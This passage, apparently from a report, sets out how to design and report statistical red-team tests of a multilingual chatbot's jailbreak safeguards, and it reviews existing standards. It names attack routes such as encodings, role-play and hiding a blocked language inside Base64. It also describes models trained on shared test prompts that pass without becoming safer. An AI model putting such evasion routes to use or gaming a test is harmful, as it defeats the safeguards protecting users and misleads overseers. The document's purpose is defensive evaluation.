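2. Choose 20 cells in advance because many users speak the language, because similar systems have failed there, or because attackers could easily try them. Make another 49 attempts in each, or 980.
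3. Continue in the five most important of these cells until each has 299 attempts, which adds 1,200.

This takes 3,380 attempts, less than half of the full 5% plan. If all of them fail, the results support these limits:

| Cells | Attempts per cell | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 299 | 1% |
| 15 | 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 26% |

The operator therefore gives up most of the assurance in 100 cells. Ten attempts will usually find a weakness that works 20% of the time, but 60% of such tests will miss one that works 5% of the time. The results would no longer be enough to support the original claim that fewer than 5% of attempts succeed in any of the six languages. The operator would have to limit the claim to the 20 priority cells or pay for more attempts.

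FAR.AI's staged test dropped attacks that did badly in the early rounds. That suits a search for universal jailbreaks, but an operator who wants to rule out a 5% success rate has to keep testing a cell even if its early attacks fail.

Another option is to choose 30 cells so that every pair of settings, such as Welsh with Base64, Welsh with a story, or Base64 with a story, appears at least once. Software testers often use this method. At 59 attempts per cell, the test takes 1,770 attempts, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when someone writes a story in Welsh and then encodes it in Base64.

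The controls add 2,400 attempts, bringing the staged plan to 5,780. Half of the added attempts are harmless questions, ten per cell, and the other half are attacks on the weak model, also ten per cell. Harmless questions with known answers can also serve as the comprehension check unless the chatbot refuses them. Ten harmless questions are too few to measure over-blocking in one cell, but the 200 in each language give a rate accurate to within about seven percentage points.

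The design so far covers one type of harm and one message at a time. Covering five types of harm would take 600 cells, and adding a ten-message version of each would bring the total to 1,200. Letting the adaptive testers explore long conversations is more sensible than filling a grid that size, provided the operator doesn't claim that the grid's statistical limits also apply to conversations.

The tester should report the worst cell along with the average. When Emmerson and colleagues scored each item by a model's worst reply across several rewrites, the safety scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. Chance explains some of that fall, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below their average. In the 120-cell plan, if the true success rate were 2% everywhere, the worst cell would usually show four or five successes in 59 attempts, or about 7% to 8%. The tester should rerun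 the worst cells with new requests before concluding that their true success rates are higher than the rest.

### Testing again after changes

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. A new model, a retrained filter, a different blocking threshold or a change to the chatbot's instructions can introduce a weakness, and new jailbreaks can expose one even if the system hasn't changed. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red-teaming in cycles, especially after a structural change, and warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible.

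After a small change, a reasonable minimum is to rerun every attack that has ever worked, a sample from each language and text form, and the harmless requests, since a fix may block more legitimate users. A new model or filter should get the full test of all 5,780 attempts.

The computing environment can also affect test results. In the ten-language exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Singapore ran every test, then Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones to check for such effects.

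### What existing standards ask for

MLCommons has the most concrete procedure. It sends each model 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, then applies jailbreaks to the same requests. Its October 2026 release covers only single messages. Attacks using encodings, direct override attempts or small perturbations produced unsafe replies 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. Maple and colleagues caution that the rate for encodings may be low because models couldn't read them.

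The release doesn't compare languages. MLCommons says version 0.5 was English-only, and *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* had promised multiple languages for version 1.0. MLCommons's ordinary safety benchmark, which doesn't include jailbreaks, covers English and French, and MLCommons lists Chinese and Hindi as in development.

The resilience gap is easy to misread because it depends on how a model handles plain requests. A model whose unsafe replies rise from 1% with plain requests to 10% with jailbreaks has a gap of nine points, while a model that stays at 20% has no gap, although it is less safe in both conditions. The plain results also come from small samples. The 1.56% baseline for violent crime is three unsafe replies out of 192. If one model refused all 24 plain requests about a hazard, its true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as 12%.

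The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

GovAI focuses on biology. It wants companies to use shared benchmarks, report false positive rates on harmless prompts, and state how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that already combines two of these measures. It scores models on refusing dangerous biology requests and answering safe ones. GovAI's seven recommendations would apply to any language or encoding, but none is specifically about either.

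Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as Emmerson and colleagues explain, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, but doesn't specify which technical tests count. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter evaluations at set points throughout its life. Independent experts must also test the model, with some exceptions. The example measures in the Future of Life Institute's summary include extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but no list of languages or encodings.

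The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and the operator of a chatbot that avoids bread wouldn't be one of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents, mostly about measurement. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 2026 on a draft about making benchmark results valid and reproducible. In August, NIST (2026) opened another draft for comment, which describes a four-stage method organizations can use to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

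NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate uncertainty from all of a benchmark's results together, and demonstrates them on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. A tester could use such a model in the 120-cell plan, so that the estimate for each cell also draws on results from other cells. The model would help less if nearly every attack failed, and it could miss a weakness confined to one unusual combination.

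The UK institute comes closest to offering a general procedure for testing safeguards. Developers state the requirements, describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and plan are sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and third parties should gather or review some of it. The procedure doesn't specify which languages or encodings to test, so testers have to choose them.

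NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals. An operator who wants to compare enciphered prompts in Welsh with story-based prompts in Swahili will have to design much of the test without an official template.

### Cost, training targets and secrecy

A small company may not be able to afford thousands of attempts and native speakers of five languages. It can limit its claim to two languages and the encodings its model can read, and test those properly. It could also block languages it hasn't tested, but this would turn away legitimate users and wouldn't stop someone from hiding a blocked language, such as Welsh, inside an encoding. Shared benchmarks would spread the cost, but they can't test each company's own filters and instructions.

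Another problem with shared tests is that developers may train on them. A model trained on the 120-cell prompts could pass without becoming safer against other attacks. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret for this reason, although the plain requests behind them come from a public set. SecureBio puts canary strings in its tests to help detect leaks, forbids companies to train on them, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't work on individual questions. NIST is trying a more secure approach, testing models on data that their developers never see. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the program begins with image analysis, so it will be a while before it could help with jailbreaks.

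Secret tests are harder to check. MLCommons keeps its prompts, replies and human labels for authorized reviewers, and one member organization has reviewed the attacks. That's better than asking everyone to trust the published score, but a member is less independent than an outside auditor.

Publishing results can also help attackers, who can use a table of weak cells to choose where to start. Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible and judge each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They publish each hazard's results averaged across models and each model's results averaged across hazards, but not each model's results on each hazard, partly because they can't yet calculate proper margins of error at that level of detail. But withholding results isn't always safer. Child-safety experts told them that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help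 organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish these in future.

Withholding everything can leave officials to act without good evidence. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how concerns about Claude Fable's safeguards reached the US government through informal talks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. An independent test with published limits might not have changed the decision, but it would have given both sides better evidence to discuss.

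The tester can publish most of what readers need without revealing a working prompt. For the 120-cell plan, the tester should report weak cells to the developer first, and the public version can group them by language or type of attack until the developer fixes them.

### What a test report should state

- The claim, the assumed attacker and the definition of success, and when the tester fixed them
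- The exact model version, filters, instructions and settings, and the dates of the test
- The harms, languages, text forms, framings and numbers of turns, and which combinations the tester skipped
- How many different requests and templates the tester used, and how many attempts went to each cell
- The successes and the 95% upper limit for each cell or published group, with the worst result beside the average
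- The share of prompts that the model understood and the share of harmless requests that the system refused, by language and text form
- The results for the weak model and for held-out attacks
- Which layer stopped the attacks that failed
- Who attacked the system, what they knew about its safeguards, and how many hours, queries and dollars they spent
- The judge's error rates in each language, how many people labeled the replies, and how the tester chose those replies
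- Who paid for the test, what the tester withheld and why, and which outsiders have seen the full evidence
- Any changes to the system since the test, and what would trigger the next one
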